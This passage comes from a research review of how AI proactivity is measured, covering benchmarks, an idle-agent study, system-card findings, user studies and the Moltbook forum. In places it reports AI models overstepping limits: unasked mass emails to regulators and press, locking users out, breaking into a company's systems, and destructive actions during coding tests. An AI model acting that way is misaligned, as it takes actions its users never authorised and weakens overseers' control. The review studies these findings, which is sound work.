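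The calculation also assumes that she would have reported her six conversations whatever they contained. Suppose an assistant's true rate of initiative is one in three conversations and memory has no effect on it. The probability of no initiative in three conversations is then 8/27, and the probability of initiative in at least two of the next three is 7/27. The probability of both is about 8%. If a thousand users tried the same thing, roughly 77 would see no initiative with memory off and at least two cases with it on, and those users would have the most reason to post about it.

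## Scripted tests of unrequested help

Case reports don't count how many opportunities an assistant had to offer unrequested help. Researchers can get that count by writing the conversations themselves. They include a detail that a thoughtful helper would act on, decide in advance what counts as acting on it, and run the assistant. If the reply ignores the detail, they count a missed opportunity. A set of these conversations, with a scoring rule for each, can serve as a benchmark, a fixed test given to many models under the same conditions.

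*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of this kind built from simulated conversations. In one conversation, a user who has spent several turns preparing an installation for an event says that her paperwork is final and that she will load the hatchback after work the next day. One model called it a clean plan and told her to drive safe. Another gave her packing advice she hadn't asked for, suggesting that she load the car in reverse order of installation so that the projector stand and extension cord would come out first.

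### What ProactBench counts

Write *u*ᵢ for the user's *i*-th message and *a*ᵢ for the assistant's reply to it. The history at turn *t* is everything up to and including the user's latest message:

*H* = (*u*₁, *a*₁), …, (*u*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), *u*ₜ

The reply *a*ₜ is proactive if it addresses a need that *H* implies but does not state. Harfi and colleagues use the term *anchors* for the details that imply the need, such as the hatchback.

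The definition excludes following an instruction, however well the model does it. It excludes routine clarification, meaning a question about something the user has already mentioned, although a question about an unstated implication can count. It also excludes closing phrases such as "let me know if you need anything", which a model could add to any conversation without reading it.

Harfi and colleagues call each turn that they score a "trigger". This is not the trigger that starts a run, which in ProactBench is always a user's message, so "scored turn" is a safer name. There are three types:

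- **Emergent** turns come early, usually in the first three. The model has to infer a need from a single detail.
- **Critical** turns usually fall between the fourth and the seventh. The model has to combine at least two details into a new conclusion. One user, about to leave on a two-night road trip, mentions ripe tomatoes and wilting lettuce at home. The reply that passed pointed out that they wouldn't last until she got back.
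- **Recovery** turns come near the end, after the user has signalled that the task is complete. The model has to add something useful for what comes next, tied to an earlier detail. The hatchback turn belongs here.

ProactBench's pass rate measures how often a model supplied a useful inference where the test had an opening for one, which is not quite the same as how often it took initiative. A generic offer of more help is initiative under the three questions for labelling an act, but it fails in ProactBench, as does an unrequested suggestion unrelated to the user's situation. A careful coder might also call some passes reactive. In one emergent turn, a user asked what goes into a design review package and mentioned that her coordinator was away. The reply that passed warned her about the schedule and suggested marking the drawings as preliminary, which is arguably just a good answer to her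 question.

### How the conversations and scores come about

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote scenarios about fictional users based on synthetic profiles of Americans. Each scenario has a stated request, a goal the user doesn't mention, and two or three details that hint at that goal. In one, a shop employee asks for a one-page summary of cash and waste figures, but her real aim is to persuade her manager to give her more responsibility.

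A program called the planner, which also runs on GPT-5.4, then directs the conversation, while a second program writes the user's messages. Before the assistant replies, the planner decides whether to score the reply and writes down what would pass, earn partial credit or fail. Setting these criteria in advance avoids the hindsight that weakened the case reports.

The assistant sees only the conversation, not the rule or the user's profile, and it is not told that the test concerns proactivity, so it cannot simply produce what the rule describes. It might still guess that the conversation is artificial. The planner releases at most one main detail per message, because if the user listed everything at once, the test would measure reading comprehension instead.

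Users write in 24 styles, including terse, chatty and hostile ones. Neither the planner nor the judge, the model that marks the replies, receives the style description, which makes it harder for a reply to earn marks by matching the user's tone. This protection is partial because the judge still reads the user's messages, and GPT-5.4 took the style into account when it first outlined the conversation.

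Harfi and colleagues ran this process once, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. They obtained 198 dialogues containing 624 scored turns, of which 201 were emergent, 232 critical and 191 recovery. To test another model, they gave it a dialogue up to a scored turn, including Gemini's earlier replies, and collected one new reply. GPT-5.4 marked the reply against the original rule and had to quote the words that justified the mark.

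The study used fixed histories because live conversations would differ from model to model. A talkative model might draw more details out of a user and so have more opportunities to help. With fixed histories, all 16 models had the same opportunities, so an easier conversation cannot explain a difference in their scores.

### Sixteen models

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate after task completion, at 37.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 22.5%, and the other 14 models were all below 20%. The leading models did much better earlier in the conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the emergent turns, and GPT-5.5 passed 75.4% of the critical ones.

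Harfi and colleagues sorted 1,079 failed recovery replies from eight of the models. In 45% of them, the model repeated work it had already delivered, and 44% were pleasant sign-offs with no content. Success on these turns was only moderately related to general ability. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GPT-5.5 on a standard programming benchmark but passed only 7.4% of the recovery turns. Across the 16 models, recovery scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, compared with 0.80 for emergent scores and 0.86 for critical ones. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.71.

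To test whether people like unrequested help, Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring rule for each recovery turn and had it answer again. Eight online raters compared the new answers with Gemini's original ones, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new answer in 80% of the 144 comparisons that were not ties.

The comparison supports only the claim that people tend to like this kind of content when they see it, at least from one model and on one type of turn. The raters had to choose the response that was "more helpful and proactive", so a rater had a reason to pick the more proactive answer even if she didn't find it more helpful. They were also reading a stranger's conversation, and a paid reader may find a packing list thoughtful when the user, who has just said that she is done, might find it tiresome. Finally, because a standing instruction called for the new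 answers, they are instructed acts rather than initiative.

### How far to trust the scores

Each model answered each turn only once. A second attempt might have gone differently, but recovery scores varied by less than 2.1 percentage points when Harfi and colleagues ran the test three times with GPT-5.5 and with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

The choice of conversations is a bigger source of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's recovery pass rate is 30.4% to 44.0%, calculated as if the 191 turns were independent. But the 198 dialogues come from only 25 scenarios, each of which GPT-5.4 outlined in ten styles of speech. A model that happens to be good at one scenario, such as packing for an installation, can pass several turns for that reason alone, so the true interval is probably wider.

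A more basic difficulty is that a model does the marking. GPT-5.4 had also written the rules, and Harfi and colleagues worried that it might favour related models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 re-mark the replies from seven of the models on a sample of 50 dialogues, with half a mark for partial credit. GPT-5.5 still came first on the recovery turns, but its lead over the runner-up shrank from 25.5 points under GPT-5.4 to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. Its score for the same replies fell from 52.9% to 35.7% under Claude and 33.7% under Kimi.

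The scores for all turn types combined show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each received their highest score from their own developer's judge, by roughly four to six points. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but all three are in the same direction. It is therefore safer to compare two companies' assistants using a judge that neither company made.

On 45 replies graded by at least three people, the majority gave the same grade as GPT-5.4 in 29 cases and was within one grade in 42. But these raters used rules that GPT-5.4 had written. Their agreement suggests that GPT-5.4 applies its rules sensibly, but it doesn't show whether a person reading the conversation afresh would have seen the same unstated need.

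Gemini's earlier replies may also affect the scores. A model that would have given the packing advice at turn five cannot give it there, and a model that receives many plain, reactive answers as its own earlier replies may continue that way. When Harfi and colleagues rebuilt 20 of the dialogues with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, most of the 11 other models they compared scored higher. They suggest that Gemini's conversations were slightly harder. Imitation would have the same effect, and the rebuilt dialogues also had different scored turns, so the cause is unclear. The order of the models stayed similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 means an identical order), but the correlation was only 0.59 for the recovery turns.

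### Three other meanings of "proactive"

Other tests of proactivity measure quite different behaviour. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, in which a model receives about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to a fictional office worker. Some of these contain evidence of one problem, such as missing documentation. The model has to identify the relevant documents, describe the problem, choose the one right action from a list of about 25, and supply details such as the recipient of a reminder.

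In October 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 shared the best score for the action, 40%. That average includes half marks, so they may have fully solved less than 40% of the problems. By April 2026, Harfi and colleagues were testing successors to both models, so current models may score higher.

In PROBE, the model's task is to find a problem that nobody has pointed out, and it must return a problem and a remedy every time. A correct answer is therefore a reaction to a difficult request, whereas an office worker who looked for such problems without being asked would be showing initiative.

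Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested whether an agent asks about a preference before it needs the answer. Suppose a user avoids crowded or loud events but hasn't told the agent. If the agent doesn't ask during an earlier, related task, it may later accept an invitation to a crowded event for her while she is offline. Wu and colleagues gave 20 fictional users 284 hidden preferences and tied each preference to one later task. A program compares the agent's first relevant decision with the required action, so the final score does not depend on a model's judgment.

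Eight models passed between 15.0% and 23.7% of the later tasks when given no advice about asking questions. When Wu and colleagues told them the relevant preference, they passed between 82.5% and 96.7%, so the models could nearly always use the information but rarely obtained it. The pass rate does not measure how often a model asked, however. MiniMax M2.7 passed 21.3% of the tasks in a version that encouraged questions, although its recorded rate of asking about lasting preferences was zero to two decimal places.

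*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of more than 500 hours of computer use by real people, mostly students, and identifies the moments when someone turned to an AI assistant. A model receives a record of the preceding five minutes and has to decide whether to step in. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best accuracy from prompting alone, at 64.4%.

Further training helped, especially on real data. A small Llama model reached 74.0% after training on real recordings but only 62.1% after training on the same amount of synthetic data. People's behaviour evidently contains patterns that a model's imitation lacks, which is a reason for caution about every test with invented users, including ProactBench.

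ProAgentBench also includes moments when the right decision is to leave the person alone. ProactBench has none, because all 624 of its scored turns contain an unstated need by design. On ProactBench, a model that volunteered advice at every opportunity would not be penalized for intruding, provided that some of the advice was relevant.

How much this matters depends on how often people need help. Judging by the published figures, about half of the test moments in ProAgentBench called for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 stepped in at 81.1% of those moments, and 60.8% of all its interventions were correct. For every 100 moments when help was needed, it therefore made 81 correct interventions and about 52 mistaken ones. Since moments when help wasn't needed were about as common, it interrupted at about 52% of them.

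Suppose that only one moment in twenty calls for help. Out of 1,000 moments, the model would step in at 41 of the 50 that called for help and at about 497 of the 950 that did not, so only about one interruption in thirteen would be justified. The real share would probably be higher, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose quiet moments that resembled moments of need. Still, a model can do fairly well on a balanced test and interrupt too often for users to tolerate.

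### Why the percentages do not add up

| Test | What counts as proactive | What the model has to go on | Best result above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactBench, by Harfi and colleagues | A useful inference in a reply | An ordinary conversation | 37.2% of recovery turns passed |
| PROBE, by Pasternak and colleagues | Finding a hidden problem and choosing the remedy | An instruction to do so | 40% average score, with half marks |
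| Ask Now, Use Later, by Wu and colleagues | Asking for a preference that only a later task needs | Everyday tasks, with no advice about asking | 23.7% of later tasks passed |
| ProAgentBench, by Tang and colleagues | Stepping in when a person would have sought help | A question about whether to step in now | 64.4% accuracy from prompting alone |

The scores in the last column average about 41%, but this average isn't meaningful because the tests have different chance levels and denominators. A coin toss would score about 50% on ProAgentBench, while a model that chose PROBE's actions at random would find the right one about 4% of the time. One test's score is a percentage of turns with an unstated need, another's is a percentage of later tasks, and ProAgentBench's is a percentage of moments, some of which called for help and some of which didn't. The table therefore doesn't show that models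 are better at timing an interruption than at finding a problem.

Even within one test, the overall score depends on the mix of turn types. GPT-5.5 passed 61.5% of the scored turns in ProactBench, and slightly under a third of those turns were recovery turns. If two-thirds had been recovery turns and the rest had been split evenly between the other types, it would have scored about 49% with its pass rate on each type unchanged. Results are comparable only when they come from the same turns, rules and judge. A fixed test keeps all three the same, so it can be reused before and after a change to an assistant.

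### Inference, initiative and restraint

The main objection to these tests is that they provide little evidence of whether an assistant would start anything. In ProactBench, the model always has to reply, so the test measures only what the reply contains. Whether an assistant would open a conversation or cancel a booking unasked depends on triggers, tools and permissions that a text-only conversation doesn't have. ProAgentBench comes closer to testing this, but its program still prompts the model at every test moment.

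Useful initiative requires inference. An assistant that cannot work out during a conversation that the user's lettuce will spoil while they are away for two nights is unlikely to send a sensible message about it later. ProactBench is therefore reasonable evidence of how good an assistant's unrequested contributions would be, but poor evidence of how many it would make. A model with weak inference could still send many messages, most of them useless, if a timer ran it often.

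Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model may have failed to notice the hatchback or may have learned in training to let the conversation end once people say they have finished. Harfi and colleagues favour the second explanation, attributing the weak recovery results to a behavioural default rather than a limit on ability, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers people preferred once it had the scoring rule. But that rule was specific to the turn, so it could have pointed Gemini to what mattered. The experiment shows that Gemini could use the hint, but not whether it would have noticed the opportunity without one.

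The contrast between early and late turns is better support for their view. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the emergent turns and 17.0% of the recovery turns, a gap that is hard to explain by a general inability to infer unstated needs. The contrast is not conclusive, because the late turns involve different needs and a different standard for passing.

Wu and colleagues came closer to removing restraint by instructing the models to ask one question about a lasting preference in every session. Seven of the eight models largely complied, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions matched a hidden preference, so reluctance to ask was clearly not the only obstacle. It would also be unfair to call the models unable, because the earlier tasks were not written around the hidden preferences and the models had to guess which ones a person might have.

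A high score can mislead in the same way. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, showed models pictures that were too unclear to interpret. A model could guess, decline to answer or choose a helpful suggestion, such as asking the user to move an object that blocked the view. When De Min and colleagues replaced the helpful suggestions with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a drawing, some models largely stopped choosing suggestions, as they should have. Others continued. One chose the irrelevant suggestions more often (49%) than it had chosen the helpful ones (37%), so its apparent proactivity was largely a tendency to avoid answering "I don't know".

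ProactBench would benefit from a similar control. Researchers could replay each failed recovery turn with one sentence added to the user's message, such as "Have I forgotten anything?" The reply would be reactive, but if it included the packing advice, the model had been able to give that advice and had held back. If the advice was still missing, restraint would be a much less likely explanation for the original failure.

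## Experiments that vary what the assistant is told

The surest way to learn how much an instruction contributes to a behaviour is to change only the instruction. Researchers who study initiative have done this less often than one might expect, partly because some wanted to see what a model does without any instructions. That is hard to arrange because the model has to receive some text, and any text has some content.

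Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models tools and a memory but no task. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. He ran each model three times, for 10 cycles per run.

### Eighteen runs without a task

The set-up resembles the endless loop described on LessWrong, but its records are much better. Each cycle of the loop starts from everything the agent has written so far, including a private note to itself that follows a template for reflecting and planning. The agent can store text in a memory that lasts from one cycle to the next. It can also write to the operator, a person who gives short answers and usually doesn't start conversations. It cannot act on anything outside the program.

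Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- **Systematic production** (7 runs). The agent sets itself a project and works through it. One o3 agent read up on ant colonies from its own knowledge, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, and wrote a program to test it. It spent its last cycle looking for bugs in code that it had no means of running.
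- **Methodological self-inquiry** (4 runs). The agent experiments on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by rereading its notes, and described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery.
- **Recursive conceptualization** (7 runs). The agent philosophizes about its own nature. One Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after someone has replaced every plank. It ended on the value of finite time, after the operator remarked that he was mortal.

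| Model | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

### What the prompt had already asked for

The agents' prompt instructed them to explore, although Szeider describes their behaviour as unprompted and offers these results as the first baseline for how agents behave without external objectives. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the lines "All activity must originate from you" and "you must proactively choose what to explore". These lines called for exploration in every cycle, so only the choice of subject, such as ants or the Ship of Theseus, counts as initiative.

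The agents' choice of subject was also less open than it looks. Apart from technical notes on the tools, the prompt is almost entirely about the agent: its autonomy, its existence in cycles and its memories. The text in the endless loop suggested the subject in the same way. The operator added more material of this kind. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, the three models that wrote to the operator most often, never settled on a project in any of their nine runs. Talking to a person about their purpose may have led them to examine themselves, or agents that were already doing so may have had more to ask.

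The program put each cycle's output through a template for reflection and planning. Szeider also reports that loops of reflection and planning emerged spontaneously in all the agents, but given the template, this is a very clear case of instructed behaviour.

The main gap in the design is that every run used the same prompt. Szeider hopes the results will help predict what deployed agents do when they are idle or their task is unclear, but those agents have different standing instructions. A second set of runs could have told the models they worked for an accounting firm and that no work had come in yet. If Opus still wrote about its own nature, the tendency would look like a property of the model. A third set could have told the models they were free to do nothing. If GPT-5 then stopped after one cycle, its sustained activity in the original runs would have come from the instruction to explore.

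None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. If the 18 runs were independent, zero cases would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 15%, by the same formula used for the silent conversations.

The differences between models are better supported, because all six received the same prompt. Suppose the models didn't differ, each of the three patterns was equally likely in every run, and the runs were independent. A model would then repeat the pattern from its first run in the other two with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The probability that exactly *k* of the six models do this is C(6, *k*) × (1/9)ᵏ × (8/9)⁶⁻ᵏ, where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* models out of six. This is 1.93% for three models, 0.18% for four, and almost zero for five or six. The probability of at least three consistent models, which is what Szeider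 found, is therefore about 2%. Self-inquiry was rarer than the other patterns, and using the observed frequencies instead of equal ones raises the probability to about 3%.

I would not rely on the exact number, for two reasons. First, Szeider derived the three categories from the same runs he then sorted into them, and some runs are borderline. He counts one Grok run as production because the agent built a system for simulating emotions, but he also notes its philosophical undertones. Second, he set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, between 0 and 0.2, where a model given the same text tends to produce similar output. Three matching runs may therefore show only the most likely response to one particular prompt, and changing a few words might change all three. Low temperature didn't guarantee a match, though, since Grok ran at 0 and showed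 all three patterns.

Szeider published the prompt, model versions and settings, so anyone can repeat the runs. The study is therefore a usable baseline for how these versions respond to this prompt, which is narrower than a baseline for what models do when left alone.

### An instruction to act boldly

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic reported that the model seemed more willing than earlier ones to take initiative when it had tools. For example, when asked to make one specific change to a piece of code, Opus 4 tended to tidy up everything around it as well. In invented scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, it sometimes locked them out of their own systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police.

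In one published transcript, Opus 4 works for a fictional pharmaceutical company. A simulated user asks a simple question only loosely related to the company's clinical trial data. Opus 4 finds evidence that executives plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the regulator. Before the user can reply, it emails the American drug regulator and a government inspector, with copies to a financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organization. Its system prompt included instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedure.

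Under the rule for vague instructions, that email counts as initiative, because someone reading the prompt could have predicted that the assistant would act in an ethical dilemma, but probably not that it would send the email. The record should include the instruction alongside the email. The tidied code is a clearer case of initiative, because Anthropic describes it as a default tendency that appears without any such encouragement.

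Anthropic treats the instruction to act boldly as an important part of the cause. It warns users to be careful with such instructions, and writes elsewhere that the overly bold acts appeared only in tests that combined broad access to tools with prompts stressing initiative. But the system card also mentions similar, less extreme acts under subtler prompts. Anthropic's account does not give rates for the same scenario with and without the instruction, so people outside the company cannot tell how much the instruction contributed.

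Without those rates, it is hard to tell whether the new model takes more initiative in general or is better at following its prompt, including an instruction to be bold. Testing both models with and without that instruction would settle the question. As an invented example, suppose the old model acts unasked in 2% of cases without the instruction and 6% with it, while the new model does so in 2% and 20%. The new model then takes no more initiative than the old one by default, and has only become more responsive to encouragement. If the new model's rates were instead 16% and 20%, most of the change would be in its default behavior. A test that always includes the instruction would give 20% for the new model in both cases.

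Anthropic published one count of surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. The count came from automated audits in which another Claude model played the user, starting from 207 instructions written by people. This auditor could write the tested model's system prompt, invent tools and fake their output, and rewind the conversation to try a different move. A classifier searched 414 transcripts for such actions and found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4.

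If there were 414 conversations for each model, as Anthropic's charts suggest, the rate was 14% for Opus 4, 11% for Sonnet 3.7, 10% for Sonnet 3.5 and 9% for Sonnet 4. A standard two-sided comparison of proportions gives a *p*-value of 0.17 for the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, and 0.09 for the difference from Sonnet 3.5, so chance could explain both. The difference from Sonnet 4 is clearer, at 0.02. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4 together with Opus 4, and it had the lowest rate, so the higher rate for Opus 4 wasn't part of a trend across the whole new generation.

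The audits also did not keep the instructions constant. The auditor adapted to each model's replies and could write a new system prompt, so the four models had different conversations even though they started from the same seed. Anthropic says the absolute numbers depend on a largely arbitrary choice of starting instructions, but that the relative numbers should still be informative. This second claim seems fair when the differences are large.

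### Counting overreach in 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards treat initiative as a possible harm. The card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, although the absolute rates remained low. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the next model, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks suit this comparison because nobody designed them to provoke misbehaviour. However, the result is a ratio, so its importance depends on how high the rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

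A second test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the public product, and Astra in none.

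A fall from 48% to zero is far too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, but its meaning is less certain. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, said he did not find it encouraging to see specific misbehaviours go from a high rate to about zero in one step. One worry is that training on situations close to the test can remove the behaviour there and leave it intact elsewhere. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its explanation of how the tests relate to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This matters in practice because the always-on dots run on Astra.

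Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how strongly a rate depends on which acts and situations are counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third party's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports destructive behaviour rates of 18% to 25% in coding tests where the tester had written the opening of the model's turn, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's monitoring, fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs circumvented a restriction. The two figures concern different acts, but much of the gap must come from how often the model had the opportunity. The tests put it one step from a destructive act, while most outputs in ordinary work involve nothing to destroy and no restriction to circumvent.

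None of these numbers fully measures initiative. In the terms that Kaur and colleagues borrowed from management research, they cover overreach but not the zone of discretion. An assistant that cancelled hotels less often and warned users about trains more often would score better on all of them while taking more initiative than before. The distinction between requested and unrequested steps also applies to harmful actions. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Such an action may help the user get what she asked for even though she never asked the model to take it.

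### Assistants that speak up and assistants that wait

User studies can directly compare a proactive assistant with a reactive one. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 computer science students write three small Python programs, each with a different version of an assistant based on GPT-4. The reactive version responded only to chat messages and comments in the code. A second, proactive version also stepped in unprompted, such as when a student finished a block of code, ran the program or stopped typing. A third was just as proactive, but also showed its own cursor and a bubble describing what it was doing, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

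All three versions had the same system prompt and model settings, and the order in which students used them varied. The researchers changed the triggers and the display. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' agreement that the assistant felt like a tool averaged 5.67 for the reactive version, 4.17 for the plain proactive one and 3.61 for the one with a cursor. An assistant can therefore seem to have acquired a will of its own because of new timers and events, with no change to the model.

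The proactive versions were also rated as more disruptive. Ratings averaged 1.56 for the reactive version, 4.61 for the plain proactive version and 3.78 for the proactive version with the cursor. Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and the other cues reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant.

Their claim that proactive help made students more efficient also needs care. Students needed 34.5 seconds on average to take in each response from the reactive version and about 19 seconds with either proactive version, but the time to finish the whole task did not differ significantly between versions. The shorter times may partly reflect shorter messages, since many proactive messages only acknowledged finished code and asked whether the student needed anything else. The analysis also treats 857 interactions as independent, although they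 came from 18 people.

The logs are more informative about initiative than the ratings. Pu and colleagues recorded 398 proactive acts. Students engaged with 212 of them (53%), ignored or missed 138 (35%) and found 48 disruptive (12%). Among the more common occasions for stepping in, students took up two-thirds of the offers that followed a run of the program, but ignored about half of those that followed a finished block of code. Long pauses were a poor time to step in because a student who had stopped typing was often thinking.

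Researchers need rules for classifying an assistant's acts even when they have a log. Students' comments in the code triggered 78 of the 398 acts. In the reactive version, the same kind of comment counted as a prompt. One student reported writing comments as personal notes, not as instructions, so the same line can be a request from one person and a private remark from another.

In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied initiative in group chats, where an assistant has to decide whether to speak when nobody has addressed it. Their system drafts possible remarks during the conversation and scores each for what they call intrinsic motivation, using criteria such as relevance. It speaks when a draft scores above a threshold set by the developer, who can make it speak more often by lowering that threshold.

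Liu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations among AI participants. Half used their method, and half used a model that predicted who would speak next and then wrote a line to fit that participant's profile. Ten people compared the conversations in pairs. They preferred the new method 82% of the time and rated it higher for taking initiative. Every conversation had 15 turns, so the difference in initiative ratings must have come from what was said or who said it, rather than from the number of remarks. The comparison condition wasn't reactive, because its participants also spoke without being addressed.

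In a second study, six pairs of people chatted on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with three versions of the system: one that talked almost constantly, one that contributed actively and one that spoke only when its score was high. Six of the 12 people liked the active version best, four preferred the most talkative one and two preferred the selective one. Their ratings of initiative did not differ significantly between the versions, but with so few people, this is weak evidence that the versions seemed alike. Counting how often each version spoke would have been a more direct measure. Liu and colleagues had already noticed in pilot studies that people struggled to judge the timing of an AI's remarks and paid attention to style and content instead.

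The order of conditions can also mislead. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech agent that joins group discussions of a research paper. In one part the agent simply spoke, and in the next it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. The average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, but the hand-raising part always came second, so people may just have grown used to the agent. *Jarvis* states that this was not a controlled comparison. Its measure of timing is still worth copying. Participants planted errors in the discussion, and the researchers counted the turns that passed before the agent decided to step in. This gives a known set of opportunities and a record of acts that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) isolates timing by fixing what the assistant contributes to a group chat and asking participants which moment they prefer.

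### Tossing a coin at each opportunity

Pu and colleagues know that students engaged with 53% of the proactive acts, but not what would have happened at the same moments if the assistant had done nothing. A student whose program had just failed might have asked for help ten seconds later or found the mistake herself. Comparing her with a student who used the reactive version helps only a little, because the two will be at different points in different programs.

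Randomising when the assistant speaks up would solve much of this problem. The researchers first define what counts as an opportunity, such as every time a student runs the program. At each one, the program prompts the model to draft a message if it has anything to add, and saves the response. If there is a draft, a random draw decides whether the student sees it. The moments when the draft is hidden serve as controls. They involve the same person, task and model as the moments when it is shown, and differ only in the result of the draw.

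This design separates the initiative rate from the effect of speaking, two things that user studies tend to mix. The initiative rate is close to the share of opportunities at which the model drafts something instead of answering that it has nothing to add. The effect of speaking is the difference between what happens after a draft is delivered and what happens after one is withheld. An assistant could have a high value for one and a low value for the other.

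The experiment needs a manageable number of drafts. Suppose 398 drafts are split evenly between delivered and withheld, and students solve their current problem within five minutes after 60% of the delivered drafts and 50% of the withheld ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of just under 10, so a study of this size could barely detect it. Repeated measurements from the same few students would widen the margin somewhat.

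An points out in *When Should the Agent Speak?* that mobile health researchers already work this way. They randomise when an app may intervene and measure a validated outcome soon afterwards. If the app suggests a walk, for instance, they can count steps over the next half hour. General assistants, An argues, have no such agreed and validated outcome. It is hard to say what to count after an assistant warns someone about a train, because the benefit may come days later and the harm is a moment's irritation. Programming is an easier place to start because a test either passes or fails.

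A remark can change what the user does next, which changes the assistant's later opportunities to speak. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more remark, given how often the assistant already speaks. Some drafted remarks also shouldn't be withheld at random. If the assistant has noticed that a user is about to delete the only copy of her thesis, the program should deliver the warning and exclude that moment from the comparison.

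A program could use the same random draw to choose the days on which the assistant's instructions include the line "take initiative", while the model, memory, tools and triggers stay fixed. Each day would need a fresh conversation and a copy of the memory from before the experiment, so that notes from days with the line don't carry over into days without it.

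## Records of agents in public use

Experiments like these require the researcher to control the assistant's instructions. When members of the public run their own agents, each owner writes different instructions, and an outsider can usually study only the records the agents leave behind. An activity log still has advantages over a transcript, because it gives the time of every act and, if it is a full log, the trigger of every run. If it covers a whole service, it also includes the uneventful hours that nobody would have posted about, so a researcher can count how often something happened.

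Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, left a large public log. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that starts a language model on a recurring timer, called a heartbeat. Each agent's owner describes its personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the program passes to the model at every run as a standing instruction. Moltbook's public pages show who posted what and when, but not what triggered each run, so researchers have had to infer the triggers from the timing of the posts.

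### Viral claims and an unlocked database

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts how the forum became famous. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some debated whether they were conscious; some founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans; and others declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent". A takeoff is a rapid rise in what AI can do.

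People posted on Moltbook, a forum meant to exclude them. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that the forum's database had no protection and exposed about 1.5 million API keys, the passwords that programs use to post. Roughly 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or about 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that the flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the forum. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that people got past the forum's check for agents and ran spam campaigns.

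Because of these flaws, a person could have written any given post, though the flaws don't prove that one did. Some researchers have limited their claims accordingly. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how agents on the forum talk about their identity, says it did not verify that the accounts were non-human.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

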